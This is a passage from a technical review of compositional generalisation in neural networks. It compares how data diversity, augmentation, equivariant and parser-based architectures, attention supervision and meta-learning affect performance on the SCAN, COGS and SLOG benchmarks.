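A hundred verbs do not help if most of them are rare. Patel and colleagues built a skewed training set in which 10% of the verbs had 500 composed examples each, 30% had ten, and 60% had one. Networks generalised poorly from it, but they did well with less skewed sets, in which the number of examples rose linearly or quadratically from one verb to the next. They also needed fewer verbs with these sets than when every verb had the same number of examples.

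When the shares were equal, the transformer needed fewer examples of each verb as the number of verbs increased. With enough verbs, it reached high accuracy after training on about 2,000 examples in total, less than a fifth of the original training set.

Larger networks were more likely to overfit. Patel and colleagues widened the embeddings and internal layers of their transformers, retuning the other settings each time, and found that accuracy on "jump" tended to fall as the networks grew, though all of them were nearly perfect on a random split. Adding verbs to the training data made this drop smaller. These were small networks trained on a small artificial language, so their behaviour may not carry over to large models trained on much more text.

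### New words for familiar actions

In *From SCAN to Real Data*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried another way to help networks handle new words, linking each new word to a known one. They made ten variants of each of SCAN's four verbs, such as "jump_0" and "jump_1", all with the same action as the original. One method introduced a variant in context, with a single example such as "jump_0 twice", which means JUMP JUMP. The other gave only dictionary entries, one for "jump" and one for "jump_0", both translated as JUMP. The researchers then tested the networks on 308,240 other commands containing the variants.

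They repeated the experiment with questions about geography and university courses. In these questions, they replaced a familiar name with a new one of the same kind, such as one city with another.

| Data and method | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, one example in context | 99.95% | 99.85% | 97.4% |
| SCAN, dictionary entries | 98.3% | 99.96% | 91.9% |
| Geography, one example in context | 45.0% | 69.5% | 45.9% |
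| Geography, dictionary entries | 13.6% | 4.9% | 36.4% |
| Courses, one example in context | 36.2% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| Courses, dictionary entries | 12.8% | 32.3% | 47.4% |

On SCAN, all three architectures succeed from one example per word. In a related experiment, Shi and colleagues cut the training set from 235,002 examples to 16,736, leaving one for each variant, and the recurrent network still scored 99.92%. The SCAN results also held when the most closely related commands, such as "jump twice" and others of the same length, were removed. Scores on real questions are much lower and vary widely between runs.

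Patel and colleagues object that Shi's experiments pose an easier problem than the original "jump" split, because the input word is new but its action, JUMP, already occurs in many longer outputs. To show how much this matters, they changed the original split so that "jump" meant WALK. A transformer that still saw "jump" only once then scored almost perfectly. Lake and Baroni had similarly attributed the high score on "turn left" to LTURN being common in the training outputs.

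Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) raise a broader version of this objection in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of string operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences can compute the same function, so a new test sequence may compute a function that the model already saw in training. Transformers that learned only from final answers seemed to generalise when the training and test sets shared functions, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero when they removed this overlap.

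Shi's SCAN test has a similar overlap, since "jump_0 around left" has the same answer as "jump around left", which is in the training data. The success on this test shows that a network can quickly learn a synonym, which is useful but narrower than composing a new meaning. Patel and colleagues avoid this overlap in their experiments. JUMP occurs in their training data only as a complete output, so no composed "jump" command can share its answer with a training command.

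### Adding constructions instead of words

These experiments all added words to the training data. The structural tests in COGS, where transformers had done worst, require a network to use a familiar kind of phrase in a new position. Moisio and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that more varied training data works for both new words and new structures. They define the type diversity of a grammatical type as the number of different constructors, or rules, that build expressions of that type. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one constructor, which combines a determiner with a noun. "A cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" come from a second, which adds a prepositional phrase.

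Training data with only these four phrases has a noun-phrase diversity of two. Adding "a dog on a rug" doesn't change that, but adding "a lazy man" raises it to three. Each word counts as a constructor of its own type, so Patel and colleagues had raised the type diversity of verbs without using the term. The count depends on the grammar the researcher chooses, but few linguists would dispute that "a cat", "a big cat" and "a cat on a mat" are all noun phrases.

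The original COGS data contain only three kinds of noun phrase: proper nouns, simple phrases such as "a cat", and phrases with a prepositional phrase, which occur as objects but never as subjects. Moisio and colleagues added other kinds as both subjects and objects, and tested whether a transformer could then interpret a prepositional phrase in the subject. They trained 12 networks on each version of the data and counted a formula as correct regardless of the order of its parts. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

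| Added to the training data | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Participle phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| Participle phrases in objects | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
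| Two artificial constructions | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The first row is a control for dataset size. The additions enlarged the training data from 1.66 million to 2.66 million tokens, so Moisio and colleagues also enlarged the original data by 60%, swapping words in existing sentences to make new ones. Accuracy changed little, from 2.1% to 1.7%.

The verb tenses are a second control, because they make the data more varied without adding new kinds of noun phrase. The theory predicts that they should not help much, and the four-point rise is well within the variation between runs. Bruns's finding also fits the theory. He added familiar prepositional phrases in one new position, the recipient. In Moisio and colleagues' terms, this left the number of noun-phrase constructors unchanged, and accuracy on subjects did not significantly improve.

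The jump from 73.3% to 92.4% is less clear evidence for diversity itself. The artificial constructions have the form "the dog a2 a deck", in which the invented word "a2" links two noun phrases just as "on" does. Their logical form also matches that of a prepositional phrase except for the label. The network still has to connect the two constructions, so this is not just a lexical test, but the resemblance probably helped. Similarity also mattered in another case that Moisio and colleagues discuss, where language models learned the unusual pattern "a beautiful five days" without ever seeing it, from training text that contained related patterns such as "the beautiful five days".

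On SLOG, the larger set of structural tests, making the training data more varied and changing the output notation together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Moisio and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the new noun phrases. The gain was very uneven, with accuracy rising from nearly zero to about 80% for noun phrases nested in the middle of a sentence, but only from zero to 1.8% for subjects containing a relative clause.

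The new tenses had helped little on COGS, but they did help with questions such as "What did Liam notice that Benjamin ate?". The formulas mark the tense of each verb. In the earlier data every verb had the same tense, so assigning a tense to the wrong verb was penalised little. Once tenses varied, errors that consisted only of mixing up the verbs' variables fell from 22.9% of mistakes on these questions to 2.6%. Varied data can therefore help by making a distinction matter more in training, an effect that a count of constructors does not measure.

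### Words and structures under equal conditions

COGS has about 400 nouns and only three kinds of noun phrase, so its lexical and structural tests differ in diversity as well as in kind. To compare the two fairly, Moisio and colleagues built 120 variants of SCAN with invented items at three levels:

- **Verbs.** "Jump" appeared only by itself, alongside 0 to 90 new verbs.
- **Verb phrases.** "Opposite" appeared only in "walk opposite right", alongside 0 to 90 new constructions, such as "walk ava left" for LTURN WALK LTURN.
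- **Combinations of three phrases.** These replaced "twice" and "thrice", and each repeated or reordered its phrases in a fixed way. One appeared in a single simple example, alongside up to 16 new ones.

Fourteen transformers were trained on each variant, and the training sets were all close to the same size except the one with nothing added. As constructors of the tested type were added, accuracy rose from 0–3% to 60–90% at all three levels. New structures were no harder to learn to use than new words. This is good evidence against the view that transformers have a special weakness with structure, at least in this small language, where a single distinctive word marks each construction.

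Diversity at one level sometimes affected accuracy at another. With ten added verbs, adding 90 new verb phrases raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 added verbs, adding 90 new verb phrases lowered it from 93% to 76%, because the training set had a fixed size and each verb therefore had fewer examples. For verb phrases, the gains levelled off after 60 additions. By then the sampling had used up the short constructions most like "opposite", and the remaining additions had longer outputs, so the kind of variety may again have mattered as well as the amount.

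In these experiments, accuracy rose with compound divergence instead of falling. Adding verbs to the training data raises divergence even when the test commands are unchanged. If the new verbs account for half the training combinations, the share of each old combination halves. This multiplies the sum in the divergence formula by 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93, which raises the divergence.

The method requires individual words and rules to be about equally common in training and test, and the new verbs also upset that balance, which a defender of the measure could cite in reply. But Keysers and colleagues had reported that earlier experiments with unbalanced words generally had lower accuracy and still followed the same trend. In the variants by Moisio and colleagues, accuracy also rose with this imbalance.

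### Augmentation that supplies the missing combinations

Some augmentation methods instead raise scores by recombining fragments of the training examples. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) introduced the rule that if two fragments occur in the same context at least once, either can replace the other elsewhere. From "She picks the wug up" and "She puts the wug down", the rule infers that "picks … up" can go wherever "puts … down" does. In SCAN, "jump" and "run" both occur as complete commands, so the method creates new examples by replacing "run" with "jump" in longer commands.

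This produced 395 extra training examples and raised an LSTM's accuracy on "jump" from 0% to 87%. Accuracy on "around right" rose from 0% to 82%. But 5% of the "jump" test commands and 1% of the "around right" ones were now in the training data. Patel and colleagues argue that passing under these conditions does not show that a network can generalise compositionally, because the split no longer keeps "jump" out of longer training commands.

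The network still had to interpret the other 95% of the test commands, which is a real ability but an easier one than the original test demands. Bastings and colleagues had already found that a recurrent network with attention reached 80.3% after training on just four composed "jump" commands. In Andreas's experiment, the program makes the crucial inference that "jump" belongs with "run", and the network learns from the result. Andreas describes the method as supplying a compositional inductive bias, so it is close to a built-in prior even though it works through the data.

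*Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) replaces the fixed rule with a generator, a network that learns how to recombine examples. The model trained on the generated data does more than copy it. The generator wrongly translated "walk twice after jump twice" as three jumps and a walk, but the model translated it correctly. The model also interpreted "run right after jump twice" correctly, although the generator had never produced that command.

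By contrast, Jiang, Zhou, Patel, Moisio and their colleagues added new members of a category and left the tested member out of every new combination. Moisio and colleagues insist on this distinction because much of the augmentation literature counts recovering test examples as a success. Recovering them may be the right goal when building a working system, but it removes the need to generalise.

### How far the results reach

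The researchers who kept the test combinations out of the training data still chose their additions to suit the test. Patel and colleagues added verbs because the test concerned a verb, and Moisio and colleagues added noun phrases because theirs concerned a noun phrase. Zhou and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require knowing what the test is. It makes many copies of every word in the vocabulary, including words such as "twice", and rewrites the training data with the copies. With 200 copies, this raised accuracy on "around right" from 19.9% to 95.5%, so targeted additions are not essential on SCAN. On GeoQuery, the gain was about one point.

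Moisio and colleagues also argue that the original benchmarks are the unnatural ones, because English has many kinds of noun phrase that COGS lacks, such as "the cat's owner" and "my friend Bob". This is plausible for adjectives and relative clauses, but they needed two invented constructions to get beyond 73.3%. They did not add the other kinds of English noun phrase, so it is still untested whether natural variety alone would do as well.

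The large differences between runs are another reason for caution. When average accuracy on COGS was 55.4%, the standard deviation was 18.2 points. For "jump" on SCAN with twofold augmentation, it was 17.7 points. At these middle levels of variety, more than one solution fits the data, and which one the network finds depends partly on its random starting weights. The spread shrinks as variety increases, to 1.9 points in the last COGS experiment and 0.04 points with 200-fold augmentation on SCAN. Moisio and colleagues also tested only transformers, with one group of settings per experiment, so their structural results may not hold for recurrent networks.

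Accuracy often levels off below 100%, and Moisio and colleagues do not claim that more diversity would make it perfect. A learner that applied one rule to all verbs should not get "jump" right in most commands and wrong in a few. Even perfect scores would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand, because the same architecture fails when the data are less varied.

How little variety is enough remains a problem for standard models. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, studied it in a version of SCAN with eight verbs, where every command joins two clauses. In training, one verb never appeared before "and", only after it, and the test put it in the missing position. For commands joined by "after", they reversed the arrangement. They measured the variety of verbs in the clause where the restricted verb did appear by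 its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each verb's share. Entropy is 0 bits if the clause always contains the same verb and 3 bits if all eight are equally common.

Recurrent, convolutional and transformer models all generalised well at high entropy and poorly at low entropy, such as 1 bit. At the same entropy, training a transformer on 6,000 examples instead of 3,000 made little difference, and larger networks did no better. The distribution of the verbs did matter. At 2 bits, the transformer scored about 80% when only four of the eight verbs occurred, all equally often. It scored close to 100% when all eight occurred, even though the restricted verb filled about 63% of the positions and each of the others only about 5%. This is consistent with the failure on skewed data that Patel and colleagues found, because 5% of 6,000 examples is still about 300, whereas most of the verbs in their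 skewed set had one example each.

Wold and colleagues also tested a network whose architecture treats all verbs as interchangeable. It solved the task at every level, including 0 bits.

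## What do built-in priors add, and what do they assume?

The last network that Wold and colleagues tested needed no variety in its training data because its architecture already treated every verb alike. Mathematicians call this kind of property equivariance. In 2020, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed that compositionality in language is a form of equivariance, and they designed sequence-to-sequence models that are equivariant by design (*Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*).

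### Interchangeable words

Let f be the function that turns commands into actions, and let g be a swap of symbols. The function is equivariant to g if, for every command x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Suppose g swaps "walk" with "jump" in commands and WALK with JUMP in outputs, and leaves everything else unchanged. Applying g to a command and then translating it gives the same result as translating the command first and then applying g to the output.

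1. Let x be "walk twice", which appears in training. The network has learned that f(x) is WALK WALK.
2. Swapping the verbs gives g·x, which is "jump twice". This command never appears in training.
3. Swapping the actions in the learned answer gives g·f(x), which is JUMP JUMP.
4. The condition makes the two sides equal, so f("jump twice") must be JUMP JUMP.

The same argument applies to every longer "jump" command whose "walk" counterpart the network gets right. It also applies to "around right" when "left" is exchanged with "right" and LTURN with RTURN, because the training data contain "around left".

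To impose the condition, a designer has to know which words are interchangeable and how a swap changes the output. This knowledge is most of what a network must learn to solve the "jump" split. With the pairing above, the condition alone fixes the meaning of "jump". It also rules out exceptions, so the network could not learn a language in which "jump twice" followed a different pattern from "walk twice".

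*Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) describes the original equivariant network's results on SCAN as impressive and builds on its design. But equivariance does not help with length. A swap replaces symbols one for one, so g·f(x) has as many actions as f(x), and correct short outputs put no constraint on longer ones. Nor are "twice" and "thrice" interchangeable, because no exchange of actions turns WALK WALK into WALK WALK WALK. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared earlier architectures, including the equivariant one, on SCAN's longer outputs. The best reached about 20% accuracy, the same as the first LSTMs.

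### Separating word meaning from word order

A recurrent encoder mixes each word with its context, so "jump" in "jump twice" can produce a vector unlike any the decoder was trained on. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, split the encoder into two parts. One computes a meaning vector for each word from that word alone, and the other, a bidirectional LSTM, tracks word order. The decoder uses the LSTM's output only to set its attention, and predicts each action from the meaning vectors of the words it attends to. A network that has learned to attend to the verb two times in "walk twice" can do the same in "jump twice" and produce JUMP each time.

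Over 25 runs, this model averaged 78.4% on the "jump" split, compared with 12.5% for a standard GRU with attention. Most runs were nearly perfect but a few failed badly, so the median was higher, at 91.0%. When Russin and colleagues let context into the meaning vectors, the average fell to 42.3%, which supports their explanation. On longer outputs, the original model scored 15.2%, slightly below the GRU's 18.1%.

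Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, wrote the same assumption as an equation. Let X₁ be the information in a command about which actions to perform and X₂ the information about their order, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the actions and the order in the output. If Y₁ depends only on X₁, and Y₂ only on X₂, then

P(Y₁, Y₂ | X₁, X₂) = P(Y₁ | X₁) × P(Y₂ | X₂)

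The network learns the first factor from the bare command "jump" and the second from "walk twice". Both factors are then high for "jump twice", even though that combination never appeared in training. The network gives each word one embedding for its action and another for its effect on order. During training, random noise and a penalty on large values limit how much information each embedding can carry.

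| SCAN split | Best recurrent baseline | Two embeddings per word |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" | 14.0% | 98.8% |
| "Turn left" | 92.0% | 99.7% |
| Any verb + "opposite right" | 47.6% | 89.3% |
| Any verb + "around right" | 2.5% | 83.2% |
| Longer outputs | 20.8% | 20.3% |

Having two embeddings per word is not enough by itself. Without the noise and the penalty, average accuracy on "jump" was 14.1%, no better than the baseline. With the noise and the penalty but only one embedding per word, it was 63.4%. Accuracy varied widely between runs in both cases, but limiting information seems to matter at least as much as separating it.

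Li and colleagues also trained the network on the 14 invented instructions from the earlier study of human learners. On the eight test items that use a word previously seen only by itself, the network averaged 95.0% and people 82.8%. On all ten items, the network averaged 76.0% and people 84.3%. Both network averages equal 7.6 correct items, so the network must have got the other two items wrong in every run. Those two items required a new sentence structure instead of a new word.

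Both models have a built-in assumption that each output action comes from a single input word and that the other words affect only its position and how often it occurs. This is true of SCAN but often false of natural language. For example, English "know" becomes "savoir" or "connaître" in French depending on what is known. In the small "daxy" translation test, Li's network matched the reference translation 62.5% of the time, and its other answers were also acceptable. Bastings and colleagues had already matched the reference more often with an ordinary GRU. Ordinary networks can also do as well as the specialised ones on "jump" after training on a hundred verbs, so this prior partly makes up for a lack of variety in the data.

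### A network that operates a stack

To solve the length split, Chen and colleagues had their network control a small symbolic machine instead of writing the whole output itself. The machine has seven hand-designed operations. It can read a word onto a stack, convert the top of the stack into actions, open or close a nested level, join stored pieces in a chosen order in either of two places, and finish. For "walk twice", it reads "walk", converts it to WALK and, at "twice", joins piece 0 to piece 0. The join instruction refers to a piece by its position, so it works for any verb and for a phrase of any length.

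This system scored 100% on every SCAN split in all five runs, including the length split, which tests outputs longer than any in training. An LSTM with a stack but no symbolic operations did no better on the length split than ordinary networks.

The seven operations alone did not guarantee success. Chen and colleagues also trained the network to put words in the same category when they trigger the same sequence of operations, as "twice" and "thrice" do. Without these categories, two runs still scored 100% but three fell to about 20%. The length split's training data does not include "around right thrice", so a network can fit all of it and still apply "thrice" to "right" before it applies "around". For "jump around right thrice", this gives 16 actions instead of 24.

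The training procedure contains further assumptions. The machine could convert a whole command to the whole output in one operation, as an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model would. Chen and colleagues therefore started with short examples and searched for sequences of operations that produced the right answer, favouring those that built the answer from pieces. Nobody had to label the correct operations, but the designers had to know that reading, copying and joining would be enough. They tested the system on SCAN, the invented instructions, the "daxy" translations and formal grammars. All four tasks are small or artificial, so the perfect scores show little about language with ambiguity and exceptions.

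### Parsers that build the meaning from parts

COGS, unlike SCAN, tests whether a prior helps with new sentence structures. Weißenhorn and colleagues used it to compare standard models with parsers that combine meanings by fixed rules. One of these, the AM parser, had already parsed several large collections of real sentences. Its neural network first predicts a small graph for each word and a tree showing how the graphs connect. A fixed algebra then assembles the graphs with two operations: "apply" puts one graph into an open slot in another, and "modify" attaches a modifier.

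In "The cake on the table burned", the graph for "burned" has an open slot for the thing that burns. When "on the table" is attached to "cake", the root of the resulting graph is still "cake", so the graph fits into the slot just as the one for "the cake" would. The parser does not have to learn this equivalence from examples, because it follows from the algebra.

| Model | Prepositional phrase on subject | Deeper nested clauses | Deeper nested prepositional phrases |
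|---|---|---|---|
| BART (pretrained transformer) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Best score by any other sequence-to-sequence model | 0% | 12% | 39% |
| AM parser | 49% | 100% | 41% |
| AM parser with distance feature | 78% | 100% | 99% |
| LeAR, another rule-based parser | 93% | 100% | 99% |

Both versions of the AM parser in the table use pretrained word vectors from BERT, a language model. Pretraining does not account for the advantage, since a version without BERT, trained on the original COGS data, still averaged 74.6% on the three structural kinds.

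The jump from 41% to 99% depends on knowledge of the dataset. In ordinary English, a phrase such as "on the table" can modify any of several earlier nouns, but COGS always attaches it to the noun immediately to its left. Weißenhorn and colleagues suspected that the parser was not learning this convention, so they gave it the distance between words as an extra input. The parser did not need this input for clauses because a verb such as "said" has only one slot for a clause, whereas a noun can take any number of modifiers.

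The comparison also favours the parsers because they produce graphs, and ordinary code then puts the terms in the order COGS requires. The standard models had to write that order and the numbered variables themselves. Wu and colleagues later showed that this caused some of the models' errors, though too few to explain the whole gap on subjects.

The AM parser's structural prior did not make it good at lexical generalisation. After training on the original data, the version with the distance feature averaged 89.6% on structural cases but only 76% on the lexical cases, which recent standard models handle easily. It often built the right formula but inserted the wrong name, such as "Emma" for "Charlie". With a hundred examples of each held-back word instead of one, the lexical problem disappeared. Its remaining mistakes on subjects resemble the attraction errors that Bruns found in transformers.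 In "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", for example, it typically chose the house as the subject of "screamed" instead of the baby.

### Learned rules and supplied rules

The AM parser's designers wrote its rules of combination by hand. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) tested whether a network could learn such rules given only grammatical categories. The categories come from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which records the side on which each word takes its partners. "Burned" has the type S\NP, so it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left. "Ate" has the type (S\NP)/NP, so it first takes a noun phrase on its right. "On the table" has the type NP\NP, so it combines with a noun phrase on its left to form a larger one.

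In Wei's system, BERT encodes the sentence and a bottleneck reduces each word's vector to one of 32 codes. A small network then repeatedly updates each position, using only that position and its two neighbours, until the types have merged into a parse. Wei derived the types and the target parses from the correct formulas, so the system learned how to combine types but not which types exist.

In a single run on COGS, the system scored 100% on all 18 kinds of lexical generalisation and both kinds of deeper nesting, but 0% on prepositional phrases moved to the subject. The lexical result is less impressive than it looks because the system only has to label "hedgehog" as a noun phrase, which BERT's pretraining should make easy, and fixed code then builds the formula. The system also trained on 32,755 examples, more than the 24,155 in the original COGS training set.

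The zero is more informative, because the system had learned both to attach "on the plate" to "the cake" and to combine noun phrases with a verb on either side. But in training, every modified noun phrase stood to the right of its verb, and the system failed when one stood to the left. It also failed completely on some patterns in SLOG, the larger structural benchmark. It scored 41.4% on one category of questions, but when Wei divided that category by grammatical pattern, the system had scored 100% on six patterns and 0% on four.

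In a follow-up, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) kept nearly the same types but replaced the learned combination with fixed rules.

| SLOG test | Transformer trained from scratch | AM parser | Wei, learned rules | Wei, fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0% | 57.6% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Clauses nested 5 to 12 deep | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
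| Relative clause on an indirect object ("the girl that Emma gave a cake to") | 4.7% | 0% | 100% | 96.9% |
| All 17 kinds | 27.1% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 75.9% |

Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 92.8% when a person supplied the rule that NP and NP\NP combine the same way on both sides of the verb. The two systems also differ in other ways, but this is strong evidence that the ability came from the designer, not the training data.

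Fixed rules also have limits. The AM parser scores zero on the relative clauses in the third row because, according to Wei, its two operations cannot express them, so more training would not help. The fixed-rule CCG system can express deeply nested clauses but still depends on a network to label the words correctly. Its score on these clauses averaged 17.7% and varied widely between runs. A larger pretrained encoder raised that average to 64.8% and the overall score to 90.7%.

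### Supervising attention in an unchanged network

A designer can also build the prior into training instead of the architecture. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, using the lookup-table task that Liška's recurrent networks had nearly always failed. Each of the eight tables maps every three-digit binary string to another. The command "001 t2 t1" means "look up 001 in table t2, then look up the result in t1". The network outputs the starting string followed by each result, in this case 001 000 011.

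Ordinary training penalises only wrong outputs. Attentive guidance adds a penalty for attending to the wrong input:

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ −aᵢₜ log âᵢₜ

Here T is the number of output steps, âᵢₜ is the attention the network gives to input i at step t, and aᵢₜ is the correct attention, which is 1 for the relevant input and 0 for the rest. In the example, the network should attend to 001, then t2, then t1. The penalty and its labels are used only during training.

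In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) trained five GRUs with extra supervision on their attention mechanism and five without it, using the same architecture and settings.

| Test | Ordinary training | Attentive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs to familiar pairs of tables | 20–23% | 100% |
| New pairs of familiar tables | 16–25% | 100% |
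| Pairs including a table seen only by itself | 3–7% | 85–98% |
| Pairs of two tables seen only by themselves | 0–6% | 69–97% |

The trained networks differ only in their weights, so the ordinary ones did not fail for lack of capacity. Gradient-based training can reach a compositional solution, but it did not do so when given only the correct answers. Because the attention labels reveal how to divide the task into steps, the result does not show that a standard model finds such a solution unaided.

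Baan and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In the guided networks, two encoder units were enough to identify the current table with 98% accuracy, while the ordinary networks needed 35 units to reach 93%. Nearly all of those few units had some of the strongest connections in the network, which suggests that the guided networks used the information as well as encoding it. These findings come closer to showing representational systematicity than task accuracy does.

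Guidance stops working on longer chains of tables, where the network's attention spreads over several inputs and accuracy falls quickly. When Hupkes and colleagues supplied the correct attention at every step, accuracy was almost always perfect even on very long chains, so the network could use the tables but had trouble directing its attention. Guidance also requires correct attention labels for every training example, which are easy to produce for lookup tables but often impossible to produce for real text. Meta-learning, which also works through training, doesn't need such labels.

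Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Transcoding compositionally*, removed the need for labels by moving the bias back into the architecture. Their seq2attn model must select exactly one input word at each step, and the decoder receives that word's embedding and no summary of the whole sentence. Seq2attn scored 100% on three lookup-table tests, while a standard model with attention scored 38%, 43% and 8%. Models with only some of seq2attn's design changes did worse than the full model.

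On SCAN, Korrel and colleagues tested "jump around right" after training that never combined "around" with "right". Seq2attn scored 36.2% and the standard model 0.3%. Seq2attn made most of its errors by attending to "around" where it should have attended to "right", and then turning left. The training data cannot correct this because "around" always appears with "left", and requiring the model to attend to one word per action does not favour the correct word.

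## Does practice on many small tasks make a standard transformer systematic?

In ordinary training, each word has one fixed meaning, so a network can memorise "run twice" and "walk twice" without having to work out what a new verb means. In meta-learning, the network trains on thousands of small tasks, called episodes, each with some solved examples and some questions. Word meanings change between episodes, so the network can only do well by working them out from the examples.

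Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, applied this idea to SCAN. In each training episode, he shuffled the actions of the four verbs, so "jump" might mean RUN and "walk" might mean JUMP. His recurrent network had an external memory that held the episode's examples. Lake reserved the true assignment for the test, where the memory held only the four bare verbs with their normal actions. The network interpreted 99.95% of the longer "jump" commands correctly. The same design without the memory, trained in the ordinary way, got 0.03%.

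This was easier than the original "jump" split in one respect, because the network had already seen all the test commands in training, usually with the wrong actions. In five of the 23 shuffled assignments, "jump" kept its true meaning while other verbs changed theirs. Lake therefore ran a stricter version with 20 extra verbs and actions, in which "jump" never meant JUMP during training. Accuracy was still 98.71%, compared with 12.26% for an ordinary network trained on the same enlarged vocabulary. Practice helped much less with SCAN's longer outputs, where the network scored 16.64%, against 7.71% with ordinary training.

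### One episode, step by step

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, dropped the external memory and used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. They call their method meta-learning for compositionality. Training works as follows:

1. A program draws a random grammar. Four invented words each stand for a coloured circle, and three more are functions that repeat or rearrange the meanings of their neighbours. Under one such rule, "dax lug fep" means the colours of fep, dax, fep, dax and dax, in that order.
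2. The program uses the grammar to write 14 study examples with answers and 10 queries.
3. It joins a query and all the study examples into one long input. The network never receives the grammar itself.
4. The network writes a sequence of colours, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The study examples also serve as extra queries, which the network can answer by copying.
5. The next episode brings a new grammar. Training uses 100,000 of them.

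The weights stay frozen at test time, so anything the network learns about the new words exists only in its activations while it processes that input. This is in-context learning, the same process by which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

The test grammar has three functions. Here are eight of the 14 study examples from one version of it, which Lake and Baroni print in their supplement:

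| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | YELLOW |
| fep | RED |
| blicket | PINK |
| gazzer | GREEN |
| dax wif | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
| blicket zup fep | PINK RED PINK |
| blicket kiki fep | RED PINK |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | PINK RED YELLOW RED |

"Gazzer" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. One query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". A person could solve it this way:

1. "Wif" triples the colour before it, so "dax wif" is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW.
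2. "Zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, so "gazzer zup fep" is GREEN RED GREEN.
3. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides. The last study example shows that it applies after "zup", because the three circles for "fep zup dax" stay together.
4. The answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN.

### People and the network on the same queries

Lake and Baroni gave this task to 25 people recruited online. The participants learned the functions in stages, and the study examples stayed on the screen. Lake, Linzen and Baroni had already published the behavioural data in their 2019 study of human learners.

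| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the output is longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave every word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of "kiki" errors that kept the left-to-right order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is largely by design, because Lake and Baroni paired about 20% of the training queries with the kinds of wrong answers people give. They chose that share to approximate human accuracy. The 82.4% comes from sampling answers in proportion to the probabilities the network assigned. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten runs got every query right, and the runs averaged 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

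That is still a large gain over ordinary training. A transformer of the same design, trained only on the 14 study examples, scored zero in all ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni used the test error to choose the best point to stop training. But the meta-trained network had practised extensively on grammars of exactly this form, without any knowledge of language, while the human participants were new to these grammars but had a lifetime of language experience. Lake and Baroni present the network as a model of adult skill, not of how adults acquire it.

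In a second experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words. A network trained on such responses produced this most common human pattern in 65.0% of samples. In a follow-up, Lake and Baroni varied the evidence against the assumption that different words have different meanings. People followed the assumption in 68.2% of their responses and gave it up more often as counterexamples accumulated. The network applied it more rigidly, in 98.0% of samples. After training on the follow-up responses, the network followed it in 68.6% of samples, close to the human rate. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network needs training on the kinds of generalisation it will have to make.

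### SCAN and COGS

SCAN and COGS each have a single grammar, so Lake and Baroni made episodes by shuffling words. In 95% of SCAN episodes, they shuffled the four verbs and two directions among themselves, and did the same with the six actions. "Twice", "around" and the other function words kept their meanings, so the network could store those meanings in its weights. The table gives error rates.

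| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical kinds | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Chaabouni and colleagues tuned a standard transformer to an error rate of only 2.4% on "around right", lower than that of the standard transformer in this comparison. The "jump" result is more striking, because no standard transformer had come close to it without extra verbs in the training data.

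Shuffling changes what the "jump" test measures. In some episodes "jump" takes the place of "walk", so the network trains on "jump twice", with an action that varies from episode to episode. The test now measures whether the network can take the word's current meaning from a study example ("jump" means JUMP, which Lake and Baroni always include at test) and use it in a familiar kind of command, rather than whether it can extend a word beyond the one context where it has appeared.

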